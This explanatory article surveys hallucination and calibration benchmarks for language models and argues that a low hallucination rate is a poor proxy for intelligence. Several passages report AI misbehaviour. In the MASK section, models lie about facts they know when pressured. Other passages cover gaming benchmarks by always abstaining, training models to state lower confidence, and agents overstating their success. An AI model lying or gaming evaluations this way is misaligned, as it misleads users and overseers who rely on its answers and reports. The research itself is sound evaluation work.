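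Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 it had already published, added new ones and corrected others. It also replaced the grader, a Google model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Most of the new questions are private, to keep them out of training data. At launch, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models, so the models had gained no visible advantage from the published questions by then.

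The benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them will mislead an ordinary user. Its questions are deliberately hard, and a model that hallucinates on obscure case law may be reliable about country capitals. The questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written by GPT-5 might favor models from the same family.

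Artificial Analysis now includes two results from the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%. A system that always abstained would earn 5 of those 15 points. One that answered every question and got 45% of them right would earn 4.5.

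## Non-hallucination as a proxy for intelligence

Avoiding false answers is only a small part of what the Intelligence Index counts as intelligence. Someone could go further and let the rate stand for intelligence by itself. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An intelligent system either knows the answer to a question or knows that it doesn't.
2. It therefore seldom states falsehoods, because it answers when it knows and abstains when it doesn't.
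3. Testers can measure how often a system states falsehoods.
4. The measurement still tracks intelligence once developers train their models to do well on it.

Non-hallucination is appealing as a proxy partly because testers can check a date or the name of a court case without first agreeing on what intelligence is. It also fits how people judge each other, since a student who bluffs through every gap in their knowledge seems less bright than one who notices the gaps.

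### Intelligent people who are wrong

The first premise doesn't describe people very well. Some patients with memory damage fill a gap with an invented event and believe it, which neurologists call "confabulation". Healthy people do something milder. In a survey published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

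Even very able people can fail to recognize what they don't know. Lord Kelvin, who helped to found thermodynamics, argued for decades that the Earth was far younger than geologists thought. In 1897 he put its age at 20 to 40 million years, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin didn't know the answer or realize that he didn't, yet nobody concludes that he was unintelligent.

A defender can make the weaker claim that the more intelligent a system is, the better it identifies the limits of its knowledge. That may well be true on average, but it is a claim about a correlation between two abilities, which has to be tested.

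Suppose one researcher publishes 20 bold conjectures, of which 17 are wrong and three each open up a new field. A colleague publishes only routine measurements, all correct. The colleague comes first if we rank the two by how seldom they state falsehoods.

The best reply is that a conjecture isn't a hallucination if the researcher presents it as a conjecture. This excuses most of the 17, but the proxy still fails because the three good conjectures then earn no credit either. AA-Omniscience, for example, gives no credit for a hedged guess that includes the right answer. A test that ignores all hedged ideas can't distinguish a researcher whose guesses open up new fields from one who never has an idea.

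### Knowing the truth without stating it

The second premise assumes that a system that knows the truth, or knows that it lacks an answer, will respond accordingly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether 30 models state the truth when they know it. They gave each model a reason to misstate a fact, for example in a press statement, and separately asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agreed with one another but contradicted what the model had written under pressure, the researchers counted what it had written as a lie.

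Of the ten models the paper reports individually, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate on the neutral questions (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers wrote the prompts to tempt models into lying, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. All of these models are also now old.

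Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). A hallucination rate reflects both, because to score well a model must be able to detect that it lacks an answer and must also tend to admit it. The ability is obviously connected with intelligence, but the tendency depends largely on what developers reward.

### Which questions, and with what help

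The third premise, that hallucination rates can be measured, is true, but the rates depend heavily on the questions. A bank's chatbot that is only asked about opening hours might have a hallucination rate of zero in daily use, even if it would hallucinate on harder questions. Testers can reveal this by giving every system the same hard questions, as most benchmarks do.

Even then, different sets of hard questions give very different rates for the same model. In spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience. Its rate was as low as 10% in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which counts wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals on questions beyond what a model knows. GPT-5-mini had a rate of 33% on SimpleQA, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts it in a group of small OpenAI models with rates of 3–4%. If the tests measured the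 same trait, their results should be closer. Some of the gap may come from instructions, since a model abstains more when a tester encourages it to.

*HalluHard* (2026) found that models abstained far more on short factual questions than when writing long, open-ended answers. Scores on short questions may therefore be too favourable for a model that people mostly use to write reports.

Search tools can also reduce hallucination without changing the model itself. A model that invents case law from memory may stop once it can look cases up. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. In their view, search hides both unreliable recall and the lack of any memory for new experiences.

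The objection is fair if the aim is to study the model, but less so if it is to choose an assistant. A good lawyer looks things up too, and deciding when to do so takes judgement. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that judges its own knowledge poorly may search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should. They switch tools off to measure recall alone. A second run with tools on would show how well the model decides when to search, and the difference between the two rates would also be informative.

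### A machine that always replies "I don't know"

Even if the first three premises were true, they would imply only that intelligent systems rarely hallucinate. For non-hallucination to be a proxy for intelligence, a low hallucination rate must indicate that a system is intelligent. A one-line program that replies "I don't know" to everything has a hallucination rate of zero, but it isn't intelligent.

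A low hallucination rate could still be a useful sign of intelligence as long as few real models resemble the machine, just as fever is a useful sign of infection although other things cause it. Few models did when Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience. Of the 36 models they tested, the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

That changed within a year. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in the September 2026 table from Jackson and colleagues' benchmark. The model is tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Small models store fewer obscure facts than large ones, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

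Other tests have the same loophole. The honesty score in the MASK benchmark is the share of cases in which a model didn't lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model that always changed the subject would score 100%. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar loophole in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

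The fourth premise fails because developers can easily push a model towards the "I don't know" machine without making it more intelligent. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three older OpenAI models hallucinated on 30–50% of test items. An instruction to abstain when unsure cut this to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. With that instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also abstained on 10% of the items they should have answered.

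*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the same effect in two models without changing their instructions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. By this measure, the two models have equal breadth of knowledge, and their hallucination rates differ because Gemma guesses more often.

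*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the hallucination rate as a signature of the company that made the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini have rates of 98–99%, while its small GPT-5 models have rates of 3–4%. Anthropic's models average 11%, and Google's smaller Gemma models range from 89% to 97%. The gap between OpenAI's models is more likely to come from a change in how OpenAI trained them to handle ignorance than from the smallest GPT-5 models being so much more intelligent than GPT-4.1.

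Training for a low hallucination rate can still produce something valuable. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 88%, which works out at about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. The figures for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, imply about 55 right and 22 wrong. If Google had only made Gemini 3 Pro abstain at random until its hallucination rate fell to its successor's 50%, its accuracy would have fallen to about 40%, because it would have withheld right answers along with wrong ones. Either the new model was better at telling which of its answers were wrong, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld. Readers can't distinguish this kind of improvement from MiniCPM5-1B's caution by the hallucination rate alone, so accuracy has to be reported next to it.

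### AA-Omniscience results across models

If non-hallucination were a good proxy for intelligence, the models that do best on broad tests should have low hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues compared scores on AA-Omniscience with the Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten other tests, and concluded that overall intelligence "does not reliably predict" either good recall or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores well below the leaders on most tests, had one of the better net scores on AA-Omniscience.

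They support this conclusion with a scatter plot and named exceptions but don't report a correlation, so this evidence rules out a tight relation but not a loose one. They also found that larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently hallucinate less. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

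The clearest mismatch came in spring 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took first place on the Intelligence Index. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article about its release, reports a hallucination rate of 85.5% at the "high" reasoning setting. The table compares GPT-5.5 at its highest setting with its two closest rivals. Some of the figures were calculated from the others using the formulas for hallucination rate and net score.

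| Model | Intelligence Index | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 57 | 37 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 55 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 46 | 20 | 36% | 26 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 leads on the index and on accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest net score, and Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest hallucination rate. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models in the April 2026 table from Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, at 17%.

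Three models that differ by three points on the index can't show whether the two qualities are correlated over a wider range. Small samples can also be misleading. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that did better on one safety test did worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when they extended the comparison to 18 models. A wider range doesn't seem to support the proxy, though, because some of the smallest models have some of the lowest hallucination rates.

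Models that reason at length before answering do better on hard problems, so a good proxy for intelligence should improve when they reason. The evidence that non-hallucination does so is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, although giving them a larger reasoning budget doesn't increase hallucination. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the Claude models that reason have hallucination rates as low as 3%, while one that doesn't reaches 28%. *HalluHard* concludes that the effect of reasoning depends on the model.

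### How the leader can have a high hallucination rate

In the December 2026 table from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67), but not the lowest hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%.

Fable's own hallucination rate follows from its other two results. Fable got 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

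So the most accurate model has a hallucination rate about seven times that of a tiny one. This is possible because the rate leaves out every question a model gets right, as the table below shows. The table assumes that LFM3-1.7B gets 5 questions in 100 right, because its accuracy isn't among the published highlights.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | LFM3-1.7B, if it gets 5 right |
|---|---|---|
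| Correct | 79 | 5 |
| Wrong | 12 | 7.6 |
| Abstained or partly correct | 9 | 87.4 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 57% | 8% |
| **Wrong share of the answers graded right or wrong** | 13% | 60% |

The last row is what matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have been given. On that measure, Fable is far more reliable than LFM3-1.7B. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed accuracy, since LFM3-1.7B would have to get about a third of the questions right for its answers to be as reliable as Fable's.

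The two hallucination rates are also calculated from different questions. Fable's covers the 21 hardest for it, while the small model's covers nearly the whole test. Those 21 may be questions where the obvious answer is wrong or widely read sources contain errors, which makes it harder for a model to notice that it doesn't know the answer than when the subject is wholly unfamiliar. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models failed to answer correctly.

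Fable still has room to improve, because a user can't tell which 12 answers per 100 questions are wrong.

### The weight of non-hallucination in broader scores

Broad scores already include non-hallucination, but they give it little weight. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives 5% of its weight to the non-hallucination rate and 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience. In version 4, each counted for 6.25%. A machine that always abstained would score 5 points out of 100 in version 5 for its non-hallucination rate, and presumably almost nothing on the rest of the index.

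With the equal weights in version 4, a machine that always abstained would have earned 6.25 points from AA-Omniscience, if Artificial Analysis scored the results then as it does now. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest net score in January 2026, would have earned 6.25 × (0.54 + 0.12), or about 4.1. Under equal weights, the machine outscores any model whose hallucination rate is higher than its accuracy. Under the new weights, it outscores only models whose hallucination rate is more than twice their accuracy, so Gemini 3 Pro would outscore it by 6 points to 5.

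The old weights were still too small to keep GPT-5.5 out of first place. Its high hallucination rate only reduced its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 from about six points to three.

Whether 5% is the right weight depends on what the index is for. Someone buying a model to write software that automated tests will check may not care whether it invents case law. A law firm would probably want a much higher weight, and it can calculate its own index because Artificial Analysis publishes the results separately.

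In the framework from Hendrycks and colleagues, avoiding hallucination is worth up to 4 points in 100. One of their sample questions asks for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. The right response is that he never campaigned there. A machine that always answers "I don't know" would gain at most the 4 points, and a tester might reasonably withhold some of them because that answer avoids a falsehood but misses the false assumption.

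GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0 of the 4 points for avoiding hallucination, because they often made things up. Yet GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. By this definition, a model can gain 30 points of general intelligence without improving its hallucination score. A model could also score 96% without earning any of those 4 points.

### Truthfulness tests and general capability

Before AA-Omniscience existed, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* how closely tests of truthfulness track general ability. They were concerned that companies could present a more capable model as safer by reporting "safety" results that rise with capability anyway. They gave 26 chat models a capability score, calculated from 12 ordinary benchmarks in the same way as Krakauer's G. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then correlated the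 models' rankings on each safety test with their capability or, for the two calibration measures, with their accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Test | What a good score requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | 0.81 with capability |
| Brier score | Confidence close to 100% when right and close to 0% when wrong | 0.96 with accuracy |
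| Calibration error | Stated confidence that matches how often the model is right | 0.20 with accuracy |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 with capability |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

The Brier score and calibration error give opposite results, although both are supposed to measure calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, while another is right 50% of the time and always 50% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But the first has a Brier score of 0.9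 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second has a score of 0.25, entirely because the first is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues wanted safety tests that don't track capability, whereas a proxy for intelligence should track it. TruthfulQA does, with a correlation of 0.81, but the version they used is multiple choice and gives no credit for abstaining. A model does well by knowing the facts, so the test is largely another test of knowledge. Assuming that it measures something else because it has a different name is what psychologists call the jangle fallacy.

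Non-hallucination is therefore an awkward proxy for intelligence. If a truthfulness test tracks capability closely, that may be because it mostly measures accuracy, which testers could use directly. Measures that try to isolate a model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge, such as calibration error, may hardly track capability at all.

Calibration error isn't the same as hallucination, however, so its low correlation doesn't show whether non-hallucination is a good proxy for intelligence. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives the example of a model that answers every question wrongly but has zero calibration error because it reports 0% confidence each time.

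Later studies replicate only part of this work. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, sometimes negatively, with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same label. The overall pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. None of the study's seven safety categories covers truthfulness or calibration, so Desai and colleagues didn't retest the results that matter most here.

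Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge replies in several ways. Scores that gave credit for spotting unsafe actions had correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. As with the Brier score and calibration error, whether "safety" or "truthfulness" tracks capability depends on how it is calculated.

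### Accuracy and hallucination rate together

Reporting accuracy and the hallucination rate side by side avoids most of these problems. The "I don't know" machine has a perfect hallucination rate but an accuracy of 0%. A model that guesses at everything may have good accuracy, but it will also have a high hallucination rate.

Accuracy and hallucination rate together also let readers apply their own penalty for wrong answers, because multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share answered wrongly. If one model has higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than another, it also gives fewer wrong answers, so it scores higher whatever the penalty.

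When each model leads on one of the two numbers, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the user. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is below Fable's and its hallucination rate is 4%, so its accuracy can't be above about 66%. If its accuracy is 50%, Carbon gives about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Fable's 12, but it also gives 29 fewer right ones. Fable is then the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

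Adding the two numbers loses this information. Under the version 5 weights, Fable gets about 10 of the 15 points for AA-Omniscience. A model with 53% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would get about the same, but would give only about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The pair is a good proxy for how far someone can rely on a model's memory for specialist facts, but not for intelligence under most of the proposed definitions. A look-up table with the answer to every test question would score perfectly on both numbers. A fast learner that hasn't been taught anything yet would have an accuracy of zero, and a brilliant mathematician with a poor memory for case law would do little better. Factual recall has a large place only in the definition based on an educated adult's abilities, and even there it is one of nine or ten domains.

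Accuracy and hallucination rate also cannot fully separate a model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know from its willingness to guess. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and are equally good at judging which of their answers are likely to be right. One answers whenever it is at least 30% sure, and the other only when it is at least 80% sure. The first will have higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate. To see that the models are equally good judges, testers have to ask each one how confident it is in every answer, including those it would otherwise withhold.

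## Calibration and predicting one's own success

When a model gives a confidence figure with every answer, testers can check its calibration and its resolution. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model states 70% confidence, about 70% of those answers are correct. Resolution is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have no resolution.

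### Two calibrated systems

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. A assigns 50% confidence to every answer. B assigns 90% to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence levels help a user decide which answers to check.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, shows the difference. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each of Shrug's answers misses by 0.5, so its score is 0.5² = 0.25. Ninety of Sorter's answers miss by 0.1 and ten miss by 0.9, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

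To see where a score comes from, put all the answers with the same stated confidence into one group, k. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(cₖ − rₖ)² − Σ wₖ(rₖ − r)² + r(1 − r)

- **wₖ** is the group's share of all answers, **cₖ** is its stated confidence, **rₖ** is the share of the group that is right, and **r** is the share of all answers that are right.
- **Σ wₖ(cₖ − rₖ)²** is the calibration gap. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated system.
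- **Σ wₖ(rₖ − r)²** is the resolution. It grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right.
- **r(1 − r)** is the uncertainty. It depends only on accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

A third system, Boaster, sorts its answers exactly as Sorter does but states 100% where Sorter states 90%, and 60% where Sorter states 10%.

| System | Calibration gap | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
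|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrug | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sorter | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Boaster | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

The last column gives AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure of separation that most studies use. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

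Boaster is badly calibrated but still more useful than Shrug. Anyone who has compared Boaster's stated confidence with its results can read its "60%" as "10%" and will then have Sorter's figures. No such correction helps with Shrug. A system can be perfectly calibrated, as Shrug is, by giving its average score as its confidence in every answer, without any information about which answers are right.

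Many studies report a calibration error instead of a Brier score. The usual version, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, and Boaster's is 0.30. Another version is the square root of the average squared gap, which is 0.36 for Boaster.

A system that exaggerates its confidence worsens its expected Brier score. If its real chance of being right is q and it states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

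### Getting a confidence figure from a model

Testers can read confidence from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, for example, they look up the probability of "B". Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which divide the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They addressed it by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and reading off the probability of "A".

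Asking the model to write down a percentage is simpler, but the result depends on the wording. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on the school maths problems in GSM8K. When they also asked it to explain its confidence, its average confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 points, although it never gave the explanation and its accuracy hardly changed.

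A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Han and colleagues note that repeated sampling gave better calibration on SimpleQA but would take about 100 times as much computing on hard reasoning questions.

A model's stated confidence can differ from how often its repeated answers agree. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, so agreement is 100% even if the model would state a lower figure. Agreement can also be low when the answers are usually right. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four but will rarely give the same answer twice.

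Later training can also distort the word probabilities. The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested looked badly calibrated after training on human feedback, but a single adjustment that flattened the probabilities largely fixed this on three tests.

A model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than people can by reading its explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-3.5's probabilities did this with an AUROC of 0.75, while people who read its ordinary explanations scored 0.59. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's AUROC rose to 0.69.

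### Early experiments

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether T5, BART and GPT-2 gave well-calibrated probabilities on question-answering tasks. They concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got much better results from models with up to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, calibration generally improved with model size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the largest model was biased against choosing it.

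They then trained models to predict success from the question alone. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the value to predict. The table shows how well the largest model predicted success on new questions.

| New questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four subjects | Brier score, trained on four subjects |
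|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Short programs | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Training on trivia helped somewhat on every task, but the model's confidence levels were often wrong. On story completion they were uniformly low, so its Brier score was far worse than Shrug's 0.25. In arithmetic the model was good at telling the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong but, like Boaster, it stated the wrong percentages.

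It isn't clear how much of this skill came from the model's knowledge of itself. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than it predicted the other's. The small difference suggests that much of the skill came from judging the questions.

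### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. They switched off lengthy reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

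In their next experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a task done correctly and charging $1 for a failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of its earlier ones. They chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. On average, a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, while one that always predicted its own success correctly would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

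By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet earned more because it became choosier; its ability to tell which tasks it would succeed at, as measured by AUROC, hadn't improved. The models' decisions were mostly sensible given the probabilities they stated, which is some evidence that those probabilities were meaningful. But the probabilities were too high, averaging above 50% even after repeated failures.

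### Overconfidence in people and models

People are overconfident too, particularly on hard questions, and they tend to be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It may arise simply because people adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. For example, someone who always states 75% confidence is overconfident on questions they get right 60% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 90% of the time.

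In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident about logic puzzles and mostly underconfident about science trivia.

One set of questions kept the subject the same and varied only the difficulty. The models were told a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They then guessed the person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true chance came from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was under 10%.

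These life-expectancy questions also show how far calibration can vary among models with similar accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses had an average chance of 54% of being close enough, and Claude Haiku 3's had 53%, but Gemini put its chances at 53% and Haiku at 80%. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six others. Reasoning may help here because a model can work out the odds from what it knows about life expectancy, which it can't do for most questions.

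Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) included one human tester, too few to represent people in general, who got 70.5% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105 (lower is better), among the best three results. Someone with the same accuracy who stated 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103, but five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time.

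*GRACE* (2025) compared older models with human teams in quizzes that reveal clues one at a time, where players buzz once they are confident enough to answer. Even the strongest models were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong. But Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models told their right answers from their wrong ones at least about as well as people did.

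### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Models give an answer and a percentage for their confidence in it, and testers calculate the root-mean-square calibration error. The table adds later results from Han and colleagues, an encyclopedia article also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and Scale Labs' December 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark.

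| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Most accurate model on the December 2026 leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 |
| Model with the lowest calibration error on that leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 |

Han and colleagues found that o3's stated confidence did no better than random numbers, despite the apparently dramatic improvement from o1 to o3. When they replaced o3's stated confidence with percentages drawn at random, its error was 36, not significantly different from its actual error of 34. Random numbers gave o1 an error of 45, much lower than its actual error. o3 had spread its confidence over the whole range, but its confident answers weren't clearly more likely to be right than its doubtful ones.

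More recent improvement may also have little to do with self-knowledge. The ten least accurate models on the leaderboard get 4.6% of the questions right on average and have an average calibration error of 83. Among the models with a published error, the ten most accurate get 42% right and have an average error of 44. A model that stated 88% confidence for every answer would have errors of about 83 and 46 at those accuracies, so models could have achieved nearly all of the improvement by getting more answers right while staying just as confident. Even the error of 20 could come from a model with the same accuracy stating 66% every time. The leaderboard would also need to report AUROC to rule this out.

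The choice of questions also makes the models look more overconfident. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple choice. Suppose a calibrated model states 90% confidence in 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. A test made only of those 100 questions would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is strongest for the models used to select the questions and weaker for later models. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked wrong. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

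According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, miscalibration on this benchmark is one of the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. A company could improve that result by training its model to state lower confidence, without making the model better at noticing its mistakes.

### Long tasks

Self-prediction matters more when a model works alone for a long time, because a user may not discover a failure for hours. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks that involved changing real software. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work started, during it, or after seeing the finished changes.

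| Model | Actual success | Success predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the models judge it. The small drops in AUROC could be due to chance, but inspecting the solution should have raised it considerably. Plausible-looking code may have raised the reviewer's estimates. On a browser dark-mode task, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, with a sensible warning about what might go wrong. The estimate rose to 82% after the reviewer saw the code, but the code failed.

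Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 by lowering confidence in good and bad work alike. Rescaling the original estimates with a simple formula cut the error to 0.01, but AUROC stayed at 0.58 because rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order. The result is close to Shrug, in that the estimates are right on average but of little use for deciding which work to check.

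Confidence also changes during a task, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks where it succeeded. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every action on 499 software tasks and found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially.

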